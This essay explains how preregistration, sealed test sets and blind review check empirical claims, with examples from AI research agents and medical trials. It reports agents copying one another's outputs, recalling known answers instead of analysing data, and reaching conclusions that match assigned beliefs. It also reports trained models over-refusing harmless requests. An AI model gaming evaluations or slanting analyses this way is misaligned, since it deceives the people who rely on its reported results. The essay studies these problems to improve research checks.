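# Preregistered predictions, sealed test sets and blind assessment as checks on empirical research

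## Why a withheld answer can replace an inspection of the method

Preregistration, sealed test sets and blind assessment check an empirical claim through its predictions. A researcher commits to a prediction before learning the answer, and someone else then compares the two without needing access to the researcher's code, notes or reasoning. Clinical medicine, psychology, structural biology and machine learning each have their own version of this check. They all rely on the statistical fact that, whatever the method, a long run of correct predictions is unlikely to be luck if the predictor could not have seen the answers.

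The usual alternative is to inspect the method: a reviewer reads the paper, perhaps runs the code, and judges whether each step was sound. That is workable when a study takes months and a careful reading takes days. But AI research agents (language models that plan, code, run and report experiments over many steps with little human input) can produce work faster than people can review it. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) documents five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before each delivered a paper draft. The human only supplied an access key and opened a terminal. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of coding agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science, and within weeks had notes, drafts and proofs that they estimate would take them months to review. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists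 in the United States and United Kingdom. Among respondents who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. They may still save time overall, but checking an output takes much less work than auditing every choice behind it.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) extracted 3,946 decisions from the code of 223 analyses of a single dataset, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. That is about 18 decisions per analysis. From the written reports alone, they could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53% in the human ones. The count also covers only the finished scripts, and an analyst may try many models before choosing one. In an experiment by Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, each agent fitted 100 candidate models and picked one to report, which took about 15 minutes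 and cost $1.68. A reviewer who spent one minute on each model would need 100 minutes to check them all.

### Analytic flexibility

Researchers' unseen choices of data, measures and analyses can alter a study's conclusion. This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and its best-known demonstration is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), which gave 29 teams, 61 analysts in all, the same records of 2,053 professional soccer players and the 3,147 referees they had encountered. It asked every team whether referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin.

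The teams reported their answers as odds ratios, where 1 means that skin tone makes no difference. The median estimate was 1.31, which means that the odds of a red card are about 31% higher for the darkest-skinned players than for the lightest. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, but this range somewhat overstates the disagreement because the two highest estimates were very imprecise (the 95% interval around 2.93 stretched from 0.11 to 78.66). Without them, the highest is 1.71. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not, and this disagreement is harder to discount.

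The spread in results came from ordinary decisions. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. They disagreed, for example, about whether to control for a player's club and league, which the dataset recorded only at the time of collection, although many players had moved during their careers. One team leader's reanalysis suggested that including these two variables might explain why some teams had found nothing. Neither the analysts' prior beliefs, nor their expertise, nor the teams' ratings of one another's methods readily explained the spread. The raters knew the data intimately, so this last result casts doubt on peer inspection as a way to sort good findings from bad.

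AI agents show the same pattern at a much larger scale. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 autonomous analyses of three datasets, including the soccer records, and fixed in advance the quantity that every agent had to estimate. An AI auditor approved 3,303 of the runs, but these still disagreed, in one dataset even about the direction of the effect. The share of runs that endorsed the hypothesis also differed with the instructions, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset, between agents told that the hypothesis was implausible and agents told to hunt for support.

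A single decision about method can reverse the sign of a result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading data for a large stock-market fund. One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, which many agents measured by autocorrelation, the degree to which one price movement predicts the next. The median trend was +1.6% a year or −0.6% a year, depending on whether agents kept the sign of the autocorrelation or dropped it. The agents then reviewed one another's reports in writing and revised their own, but the spread of estimates hardly changed.

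Miao and colleagues come closest to showing why inspection fails. They gave agents opposed beliefs, for instance about whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state, and asked all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents reached opposed conclusions, even after the researchers had shuffled the immigration figures so that the data held no relationship to find. For the real datasets, an AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 they examined. The experts read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, and they may well have been right on that evidence, because each analysis was defensible on its own. The fault lay in how the agent had searched and what it had selected, neither of which the report showed.

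Better AI reviewers might help, but someone would have to check them too. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' paper drafts, but the researchers could not establish how accurate the reviewers were. The agents' own reviews included the flaws that human experts thought most damning, but listed them among many minor complaints.

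### What repeated attempts do to the evidence

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is nothing to find. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so a single analysis of pure noise has a 5% chance of producing a significant result. With twenty independent analyses of pure noise, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100, it exceeds 99%.

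Analyses of one dataset overlap, so the true figure is usually lower than it would be if they were independent. But an agent looks at each result before deciding what to try next. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposed beliefs obtained nearly identical estimates in the first of ten rounds, and the gap widened in later rounds. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, who named this problem the "garden of forking paths", pointed out that it arises even with a single test if the analyst chose that test after seeing the data.

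A reader who knew the number of attempts could demand a stricter threshold, but the report leaves that number out. A more ambitious response is to run all the defensible analyses and publish the whole distribution. Agents make this affordable. Gao and Xiao did it for ten published management studies at a cost of tens of dollars each, and for two of the ten, none of the valid analyses upheld the published conclusion. This is a good test of whether a conclusion depends on one arbitrary choice. However, all the analyses use the same data, and more computing does not remove that limit. If the sample contains an accidental pattern, a hundred sensible analyses may all find it.

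### A guarantee that leaves the method out

New data provide a direct check on results that arose by chance. Suppose an agent runs twenty analyses of noise, finds one with p below 0.05, and reports it. A second researcher then runs the same analysis, unchanged, on fresh data. The chance that it comes out significant again is 5% regardless of the other nineteen analyses, so the second researcher does not need to know about them.

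Hoeffding's inequality, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, gives the same idea a number. Take a finished method that classifies cases, and let A be its true accuracy, meaning the share it would get right among all the cases that the claim covers. Now draw n cases independently from that population and let Â be the share that the method gets right. Because the method is already fixed, each case is like one toss of a coin that lands heads with probability A. For any margin ε,

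P( |Â − A| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

To find the margin that holds with confidence 1 − δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 1,000 test items and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(40) is about 3.69. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.00184, whose square root is 0.043. So, with 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy. For a method that scores 80% on the test, that means a true accuracy between 75.7% and 84.3%. The margin is 13.6 points with 100 items and 1.4 points with 10,000. Halving it takes four times as many items.

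In the formula, the margin depends only on the number of test items and the confidence level, so it is the same for a two-line rule and for a neural network that an agent assembled after a thousand discarded attempts. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state a more general version that also includes the number of candidate methods among which the test data could have influenced the choice. With one candidate, it reduces to the formula above. They also note that for classification, a sharper inequality can shrink the margin by up to about half when accuracy is well away from 50%, so 4.3 points is cautious.

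Machine-learning researchers withhold answers by splitting their data into three parts. They fit a method on a training set and compare versions of it on a validation set. Because they use the validation set repeatedly, its score is no longer an independent test. They then score the final version on a holdout, or sealed test set, whose answers stay hidden from whoever builds the method and are used only for scoring. The holdout must be separate from the validation set because the best of many validation scores can be high by chance. Suppose an agent tries twenty unrelated classifiers on a yes-or-no label determined by a coin toss, using a validation set of 100 items. Each classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of the twenty will score about 59% on average. On a holdout of 1,000 items, that classifier has a 95% chance of scoring within about 3.1 points of 50%.

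### Three conditions

The guarantee holds only if the builder had no access to the answers and used the test once, and if the test cases resemble the cases the claim covers.

Hiding the file that contains the answers is not enough to keep them out of reach, because they may be available elsewhere. In pilot runs by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, some of the agents recalled the famous soccer study's published findings from their training data instead of analysing the dataset in front of them. In Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents found and copied one another's outputs until the researchers isolated them. The general name for the precaution is blinding, which means keeping the answer from the predictor, or the predictor's identity from the assessor. Miao and colleagues blinded their assessors, who were human experts, by hiding both the belief an agent had held and the fact that an agent had written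 the analysis. Silberzahn and colleagues took a similar precaution. The two people who coded skin tone from photographs did not know the research question, so they could not shade their ratings towards an answer.

The test set should be used only once because a score gives information about the answers. If the builder changes the method in response to a score, the holdout becomes a validation set. The next version of the method is no longer independent of the test items, so the first step of the coin-toss argument fails. Bounds for repeated testing exist, but they are wider.

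Resemblance is the hardest condition to enforce with statistics. A is the accuracy on the population from which the test items came. The soccer players all played in the top men's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain in one season, so passing a test on held-out players from those leagues would not guarantee a model's accuracy for women's soccer or the lower divisions. The items must also be independent draws. The soccer file has 146,028 rows, one for each player-referee pair, but the same 2,053 players recur throughout, so using n = 146,028 in the formula would give a margin that is far too small.

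A claim and its test can also use the same word to mean different things. When Gao and Xiao's agents estimated the trend in trading volume, 95% of the variation between their estimates came from whether they measured volume in dollars or shares. Each group could forecast its own measure well on later data. Withholding answers limits the role of luck, which contributed almost nothing to this disagreement.

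### The devices

Researchers can arrange these conditions in several ways. Preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses and analysis plan, made before the researcher sees the data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues for extending it to behavioural experiments on language models, after showing that 2,430 versions of one such experiment gave effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. In a blind competition such as CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, research groups predict protein structures that laboratories have not yet published. With a sealed test set, a custodian (a person or an organisation) holds the withheld answers and runs the scoring. A private leaderboard ranks competing methods on data that the competitors never see. A forecast of a future result needs no custodian, because the answer does not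 yet exist when the forecaster commits to a prediction.

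## Which research claims can be turned into a prediction that can be checked

A claim can be checked against a withheld answer only if it implies something about that answer. "This classifier is right 80% of the time" can be scored as it stands. Most claims in research papers are about causes, mechanisms, dangers or concepts, so someone first has to derive a prediction that can be scored, and that prediction nearly always leaves out part of the claim.

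### What a claim needs

The prediction needs an outcome that already exists or will exist soon, and the predictor must be unable to look it up. Long-running surveys regularly produce such outcomes, because new data are collected some time before they are released. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues used one of these gaps to run a prediction contest about families (*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, 2020). Other information available to the predictor must not reveal the outcome either. If the contest data had included each family's latest address, competitors could have guessed some of the evictions they had to predict.

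To check a prediction, researchers need enough independent instances of the outcome. Some test sets, like the soccer records, contain groups of related items. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined DROP, a reading test for language models that asks several questions about each passage. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.44 points, while accounting for the grouping by passage gave 1.34. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the grouping reduces precision as much as discarding about eight in nine questions would.

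The predictor and the assessor also have to agree on a scoring rule beforehand, because two reasonable rules can give quite different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including sycophancy, the tendency to abandon the truth when a user believes something else. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed, and combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The best sycophancy method closed 26.4% of the gap on this measure. It closed 67.7% on one benchmark and 33.3% on another, which implies about 8% on the third. An ordinary average of the three would be about 36%. Both rules are defensible, but a researcher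 who chose between them after seeing the results would be tempted to pick the one that gave the larger figure.

Finally, the prediction should be likely to fail if the claim is false. Suppose one family in twenty is evicted. A model that predicts "no eviction" for every family is right 95% of the time, so a claim of 90% accuracy could pass the test even if the model had learned nothing. Requiring the model to beat a simple baseline prevents this.

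### Eight types of claim

The times in the table are rough, and assume that the data or equipment is at hand.

| Claim | Feasible test | Time needed | What the conversion loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive accuracy | Score the finished model on withheld cases | Minutes to days | Why the model works; its accuracy on other populations |
| Improvement of a machine-learning method | Train with and without the change and compare scores on an unseen benchmark | Hours to weeks | Which part of the change helped; whether the benchmark measures the quality in the claim |
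| Result of a planned experiment | Record a forecast before the experiment runs | As long as the experiment takes | The reasoning behind the forecast |
| Causal effect | Assign the treatment at random and predict the average difference | Days online, years in schools or hospitals | Effects on individuals and in other settings |
| Explanation of a mechanism | Find a case where rival explanations predict different results | Days to years | Rivals that nobody has thought of |
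| Absence of an effect or danger | Name the largest tolerable size and test whether the effect is smaller | Longer as the tolerance shrinks | "None" becomes "less than this, under these conditions" |
| One-off historical claim | Predict what unopened records or untested samples will show | Unpredictable, perhaps never | Most of what the evidence cannot reach, such as motives |
| Conceptual claim | Usually none, though a consequence may be testable | No general answer | Nearly everything |

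Claims about predictive accuracy lose the least when turned into checkable predictions, because they are already about a score. Claims about improvements to machine-learning methods lose only a little more. Improving these methods is the usual example of an outcome-gradable task, one whose success an assessor can score from the result alone. Anthropic's study used such a task, in which agents improved the training of a stronger model supervised by a weaker one. So did the search by Chen and colleagues, whose agents proposed 1,601 methods, each limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

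A high score doesn't show which part of the method produced it. To investigate this for sycophancy, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with limits on which training methods the agents could use. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. When they could also use a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own output probabilities, their best method closed 18.7%. This suggests that the training objective mattered more than the data, although each figure comes from a single run.

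Forecasting a planned experiment only requires recording a dated prediction and waiting for the result. A correct forecast doesn't show that the theory behind it is right, because the forecaster may have known how similar experiments turned out.

Testing a causal claim requires an intervention, because a model can predict accurately without identifying a cause. In the soccer records that Silberzahn and colleagues gave to 29 research teams, a model might predict red cards very well for withheld players by using anything associated with skin tone, such as a player's position or league. That accuracy would not settle whether skin tone influences referees. Randomly assigning the suspected cause removes such associations. Where that is impossible, researchers can still test whether an estimate recurs in new data, but a bias that affects both datasets will recur too.

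To test an explanation, a researcher has to find a case where it predicts a different result from its rivals. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, did this with SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark. SycEval's creators had found that models give in more often to an objection that comes before their answer than to one that comes after, and they attributed this to timing. But the early objection always named an alternative answer, while the two milder versions of the late objection named none. If naming an answer mattered, adding one to the late objection should have a large effect in the two milder versions and little in the two stronger ones, which already named an answer. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was 49.5 and 47.5 percentage points in the milder versions and only a few points in the stronger ones. With naming held equal, the timing effect reversed in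 three of the five setups Gupta and colleagues tested. This pattern could not have been predicted from timing alone, though some third feature of the wording might also matter.

### Claims that something is absent

A claim that something never happens needs to be restated as a maximum rate before anyone can test it. No test can establish that a model never leaks a password, but a test can put an upper bound on how often it does. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 1,000 and n at 3,000, that chance is just under 5%, so 3,000 trials without a leak support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A bound of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials. Either bound applies only to the kinds of situation that the testers tried.

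For effects that could go in either direction, researchers use an equivalence test to show that the effect is negligible. They name in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible, then must show that the data rule out anything larger. Gupta and colleagues required either this test or a Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another) for every null result they reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds a check that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any effect the test finds is a false alarm.

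If a claim that ability is preserved doesn't specify how large a drop would count against it, a test too weak to detect a drop can seem to support it. Chen and colleagues wanted methods that preserved general ability, and rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% interval on at least one ability test lay entirely below the untrained model's. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, all ten methods they reported passed, although scores fell for every one, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. With 200 prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and the researchers acknowledge that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

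### Claims about one event, or about concepts

A historian who attributes an anonymous pamphlet to a writer can predict what that writer's unopened letters will contain, if any survive. But there is only one pamphlet, so even a correct prediction is a single instance. It may be easier to test the historian's method of attribution. A custodian could remove the names from a hundred pamphlets of known authorship and count how many the historian attributes correctly. A good score would make the disputed attribution more credible, though the disputed pamphlet may be harder to attribute than those hundred.

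Conceptual claims are the hardest to turn into predictions that can be checked. Suppose someone argues that an AI system with hidden goals is misaligned however well it behaves. No measurement of behaviour bears on this claim, because it is partly a proposal about how to use the word "misaligned". A researcher could make a checkable prediction about whether a panel of experts will accept the argument, but their acceptance would not show that it is correct. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes much of AI alignment research as hard-to-supervise, "fuzzy" tasks on which human approval does not indicate correctness.

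### A worked example: a less sycophantic model

Take the claim "this training method makes a model less sycophantic". A checkable version might read: *on 800 unseen factual questions that the untrained model answers correctly, a user will object and name a wrong answer, and the trained model will give in at least 5 percentage points less often than the untrained one.*

The record should also include the exact wording of the objection, because wording can matter more than training. When Gupta and colleagues included an answer in the objection, models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 points more often. When they moved the instruction about answer format from the objection to the question, one model caved 19 points more and another 7.8 points less on the same items. The record should also specify how the replies are sampled. A model that caves in 20% of its replies still holds firm in its most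 likely reply, so a test based only on that reply would miss the caving.

The 5-point threshold is a judgement about the smallest improvement worth having. Both models answer the same questions, and the assessor compares their scores on each one. Miller recommends this because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing the scores removes some of the noise from the difference. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the improvement lies above 5 points, and fails if it all lies below. If the interval includes 5 points, the test is inconclusive.

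How many questions does this take? Suppose each model replies once per question and the method really does cut caving from 40% to 25%. Say that on 20% of the questions only the untrained model caves, and on 5% only the trained one does. The difference on each question is then 1, 0 or −1, with an average of 0.15, and the standard error over n questions is

√( (0.20 + 0.05 − 0.15²) / n ).

With 200 questions, about the average size of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used, the standard error is 3.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.6 points, each way. The claim therefore passes if the measured improvement exceeds 11.6 points, which puts the whole interval above 5 points. If the true improvement is 15 points, the claim will pass about 84% of the time.

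With that many questions, suppose the method is useless and each model is the only one to cave on 10% of them. The method would pass only about once in 5,000 tests, but the test would refute it only about 35% of the time, and nearly all the other results would be inconclusive. With 800 questions, the chance of refuting it rises to about 88%. The larger number is needed because a prediction that can succeed but rarely fail outright gives its author an excuse to keep trying. The 800 must be separate questions, not 200 questions in four phrasings each.

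A model that never changes its answer would satisfy the first prediction, but it would also reject users' valid corrections. The record therefore needs a second prediction that, on questions the untrained model gets wrong and the user corrects, the trained model will accept the correction as often as the untrained model does, within a stated margin.

Even together, the two predictions don't cover everything "sycophantic" means, because it includes more than giving in over facts. *PARROT* (2025) describes Syco-bench, which has separate tests for taking the user's side in a dispute, mirroring the user's views, favouring work attributed to the user, and going along with delusions. The correlations between these tests are below 0.3, so a model's score on one is a poor guide to its scores on the others. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem when they allowed their agents to use only novel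 training methods. The best novel method for sycophancy beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. But in Petri, an audit in which another AI invents conversations, it did worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training.

### When nobody can predict the outcome

A failed prediction is not always evidence against the research behind it. Salganik and colleagues ran a contest, the Fragile Families Challenge, using data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since a child's birth around 2000. More than 750 journal articles had used the study's data. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), the household's material hardship and whether it had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver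 had lost a job or joined job training.

The competitors also saw the six outcomes for half of the families, so that they could build their models. The organisers split the other half in two. One part fed a public leaderboard during the contest, which ran from March to August 2017. The organisers held back the other part, and nobody knew how accurate the entries were on it until the contest was over. In all, 160 teams made valid submissions. The score was

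R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors when guessing the average),

where the average came from the training families. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Their typical (root-mean-square) error was therefore about 11% smaller than that from guessing the average for the first two outcomes, and about 2.5% smaller for the other four. A simple model with four variables (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it) did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams.

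The contest gives good evidence that these outcomes are hard to predict from these data, although other outcomes or other kinds of data might be easier. One team's poor score might reflect a poor method, but that is a much less plausible explanation when 160 teams used different techniques and their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. The teams also mostly failed on the same families.

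It is less clear what the low scores imply for the 750 articles. Salganik and colleagues offer three readings: that researchers understand these lives poorly, that prediction is a bad measure of understanding, or that existing theories are correct but cannot yet explain why the outcomes are so unpredictable. For causal claims, simple arithmetic supports the second reading. Suppose a programme reaches half of all children and raises their grades by a fifth of a standard deviation, which most schools would welcome. It accounts for only 0.2² × ¼, or 1%, of the variation in grades, so a model based only on whether each child was in the programme would score an R² of 0.01. A low score in such a contest therefore cannot refute a claim about an average effect. A better test of that claim is to predict the average difference in a new trial. The low scores do, however, count directly against a claim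 to identify which children will struggle.

### When there is no answer key

Some research questions have no single outcome to predict. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 and asked for a paper of conference standard. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and web access. As in a sealed test, the agent could not look up the findings, but an author of the original paper judged each result, reviewing it as a conference referee would.

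One question was whether researchers can break a language model's "persona" into traits and control each by adjusting the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a type of model for tabular data has become less accurate on new, unlabelled data. The agents surveyed the literature, debugged their machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for things like a software bug, the deadline and readability. Both reviewers found the agents' initial ideas similar to their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

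For the alarm, the agent had tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. He did not dispute the individual results, and said that in his own experience those signals don't work, so the results would have matched an answer key. Refuting the general conclusion would have required a key that included an internal signal that does work, and finding one was the research problem.

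The same paper recommended an alarm that used only the model's outputs. The alarm beat two published detectors on artificially altered data, which would have counted as a win on a leaderboard. Nguyen objected that other researchers had already published essentially the same method, which has to be checked against the literature rather than with a score. A better test, using data with naturally occurring changes, would have exposed one weakness. On such data, the alarm's score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.

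In the persona paper, the agent trained models to write in a certain style, then measured the style by counting words from a list typical of it. The reviewer, David Africa, pointed out that this may be circular, since training on text in that style produces those words. A sealed test scored with the same word list would have confirmed the result even if the measure was circular. He also criticised the choice of traits, which looked hand-picked, and asked what anyone could do with the new representation that they couldn't do with existing methods, a question with no withheld answer to check a prediction against.

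This study covers two papers, and its reviewers were not blind. They knew an AI had written the work and had already answered the questions their own way. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. But the criticisms are specific enough for other experts to check, and a second run on the alarm question, with GPT-5.6 Sol, showed most of the same weaknesses. Blind peer review is not obviously more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers in 2014 and 2021, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

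### The pull towards what is easy to score

If researchers get credit for passing tests, they may choose questions that come with tests. AI agents make this more likely because they can try hundreds of methods, but only on questions where the results can be scored. Kirgis and colleagues note that most evaluations of research agents already use narrow tasks with automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues chose their ten kinds of misbehaviour partly because public benchmarks existed for them. They warn that new or rare failures, which could become dangerous in more capable models, have no such benchmarks. Another version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has this restriction in its title.

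Optimising for a single checkable score can also mislead within a topic. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise one benchmark for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on two related benchmarks that the agents had not seen. On HarmBench, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests, methods that also refused too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that did not.

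One reply is that further tests exposed both problems, since unseen benchmarks showed that the method was narrow and a check on harmless requests showed the excessive refusals. Researchers can also build tests for neglected questions, as Salganik and colleagues did for families. This reply is sound but limited, because somebody has to suspect a problem before they can test for it, and for conceptual work there may be no test to build.

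Another reply is that sealed tests could save experts time. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a thorough review takes a specialist days. If sealed tests settle the parts of a claim that can be scored, specialists can spend those days judging whether the question was worth asking and whether the measure fits it. Leaving claims unscored would not make those judgements easier. But the gain depends on institutions paying for this expert review, and a funder that counts only passed tests will get research designed to pass them. Publishing the original claim beside the converted one would help keep readers from taking a pass on 800 factual questions to mean that a model has stopped flattering its users.

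## Fixing a prediction before the result is known

Researchers who have seen the data may sincerely but wrongly remember having expected them, so memory is unreliable evidence of whether a prediction came before its result. Preregistration provides a dated public plan that can be checked instead.

### From the plan to the comparison

The plan states the hypothesis, the sample size, the cases to exclude, the statistical test and the result that would count against the hypothesis. It also names a primary outcome, the measurement on which the main claim depends. The plan must define this outcome exactly, including when it is measured. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), an audit of trial reports in medical journals, describes a hepatitis C trial with a planned outcome measured four weeks after treatment ended. The published paper gave figures for the fourth week of a twelve-week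 treatment. Editors at the *New England Journal of Medicine* took the two measurements for the same outcome, but a patient can be free of detectable virus during treatment and relapse after it stops.

The researcher files the plan with a registry, which records the date it was filed and keeps earlier versions if the plan changes. Clinical researchers often use ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government registry that opened in 2000 and now lists more than half a million studies. Psychologists often use AsPredicted or OSF Registries, which belongs to the non-profit Center for Open Science.

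Once the paper is published, anyone can compare it with the plan to check whether it reports every planned outcome, whether the authors changed the primary outcome to a secondary one, and whether they labelled their additions as additions. Authors can depart from the plan, but under CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting clinical trials, they should declare and explain the changes. They can also explore their data freely as long as they call it exploration. The usual 5% false-positive rate holds for the one test they planned, because they did not pick it from twenty tests after seeing the results.

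### When a journal accepts the plan first

A journal can still reject a preregistered study because the researchers found no effect. Registered reports, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, address this by splitting peer review into two stages. Researchers submit their introduction and methods before collecting data, so reviewers can criticise the design while there is still time to change it. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers do what they proposed. Reviewers check this at the second stage.

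*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is hard to believe on its own. Let π be the share of tested hypotheses that are true, and let power be the probability that a study detects a true effect. If researchers report every test, the share of significant results is

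π × power + (1 − π) × 0.05.

With a respectable power of 80%, even psychologists who tested nothing but true hypotheses would find support for only 80% of them. At the same power, 44% corresponds to a field in which about half of the hypotheses are true. (The calculation treats "positive" and "significant" as the same thing, which is roughly right for psychology.)

It is less clear how much of the gap is due to the format, because the comparison is observational and researchers chose whether to submit a registered report. They may prefer the format for hypotheses they doubt, including attempts to replicate contested findings. The comparison also can't separate the effect of fixing the plan from the effect of the promise to publish. Scheel and colleagues claim only that less bias is a plausible factor.

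### Heart and lung trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large randomised trials of drugs or supplements for cardiovascular disease. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency, funded all of them, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

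None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. This comparison is also observational, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities. About the same share of earlier and later trials used a placebo (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. Industry was involved in 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. But the ordinary care of heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot call the link with registration causal.

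The type of outcome doesn't explain the drop in the share of trials that showed a benefit. Many of the earlier trials had primary outcomes such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. But among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list whose primary outcome was death or a clinical event such as a stroke, 7 of 13 earlier ones showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

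Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their authors had been free to choose what to emphasise, nearly half of these trials could have looked successful, not far below the earlier rate. This shows that the earlier authors had considerable room to select favourable results, although it does not show that they did so.

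Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its entry came before publication, a weaker condition than registering before the data exist. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were funded before the registry opened in 2000, so many of the entries were probably made after the trial had begun. The investigators may still not have known the results when they registered, but the entry dates cannot confirm this.

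### Whether anyone makes the comparison

A registered plan constrains authors only if someone compares it with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues made this comparison for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked first for a protocol dated before the trial began, and used the registry entry only if they found none.

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. The trials' authors correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT.

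The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. Some editors objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and for one trial the team found three different sets of planned outcomes, in two registries and a protocol. The objection is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving changes undeclared. The *New England Journal* also replied that any interested reader could make the comparison, which had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

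COMPare is a descriptive audit with no comparison group, so it cannot show whether registration improves reporting. It also counts a missing minor outcome as a discrepancy and does not establish how often switching outcomes changed a trial's conclusion. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of the effect of switching. These studies found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

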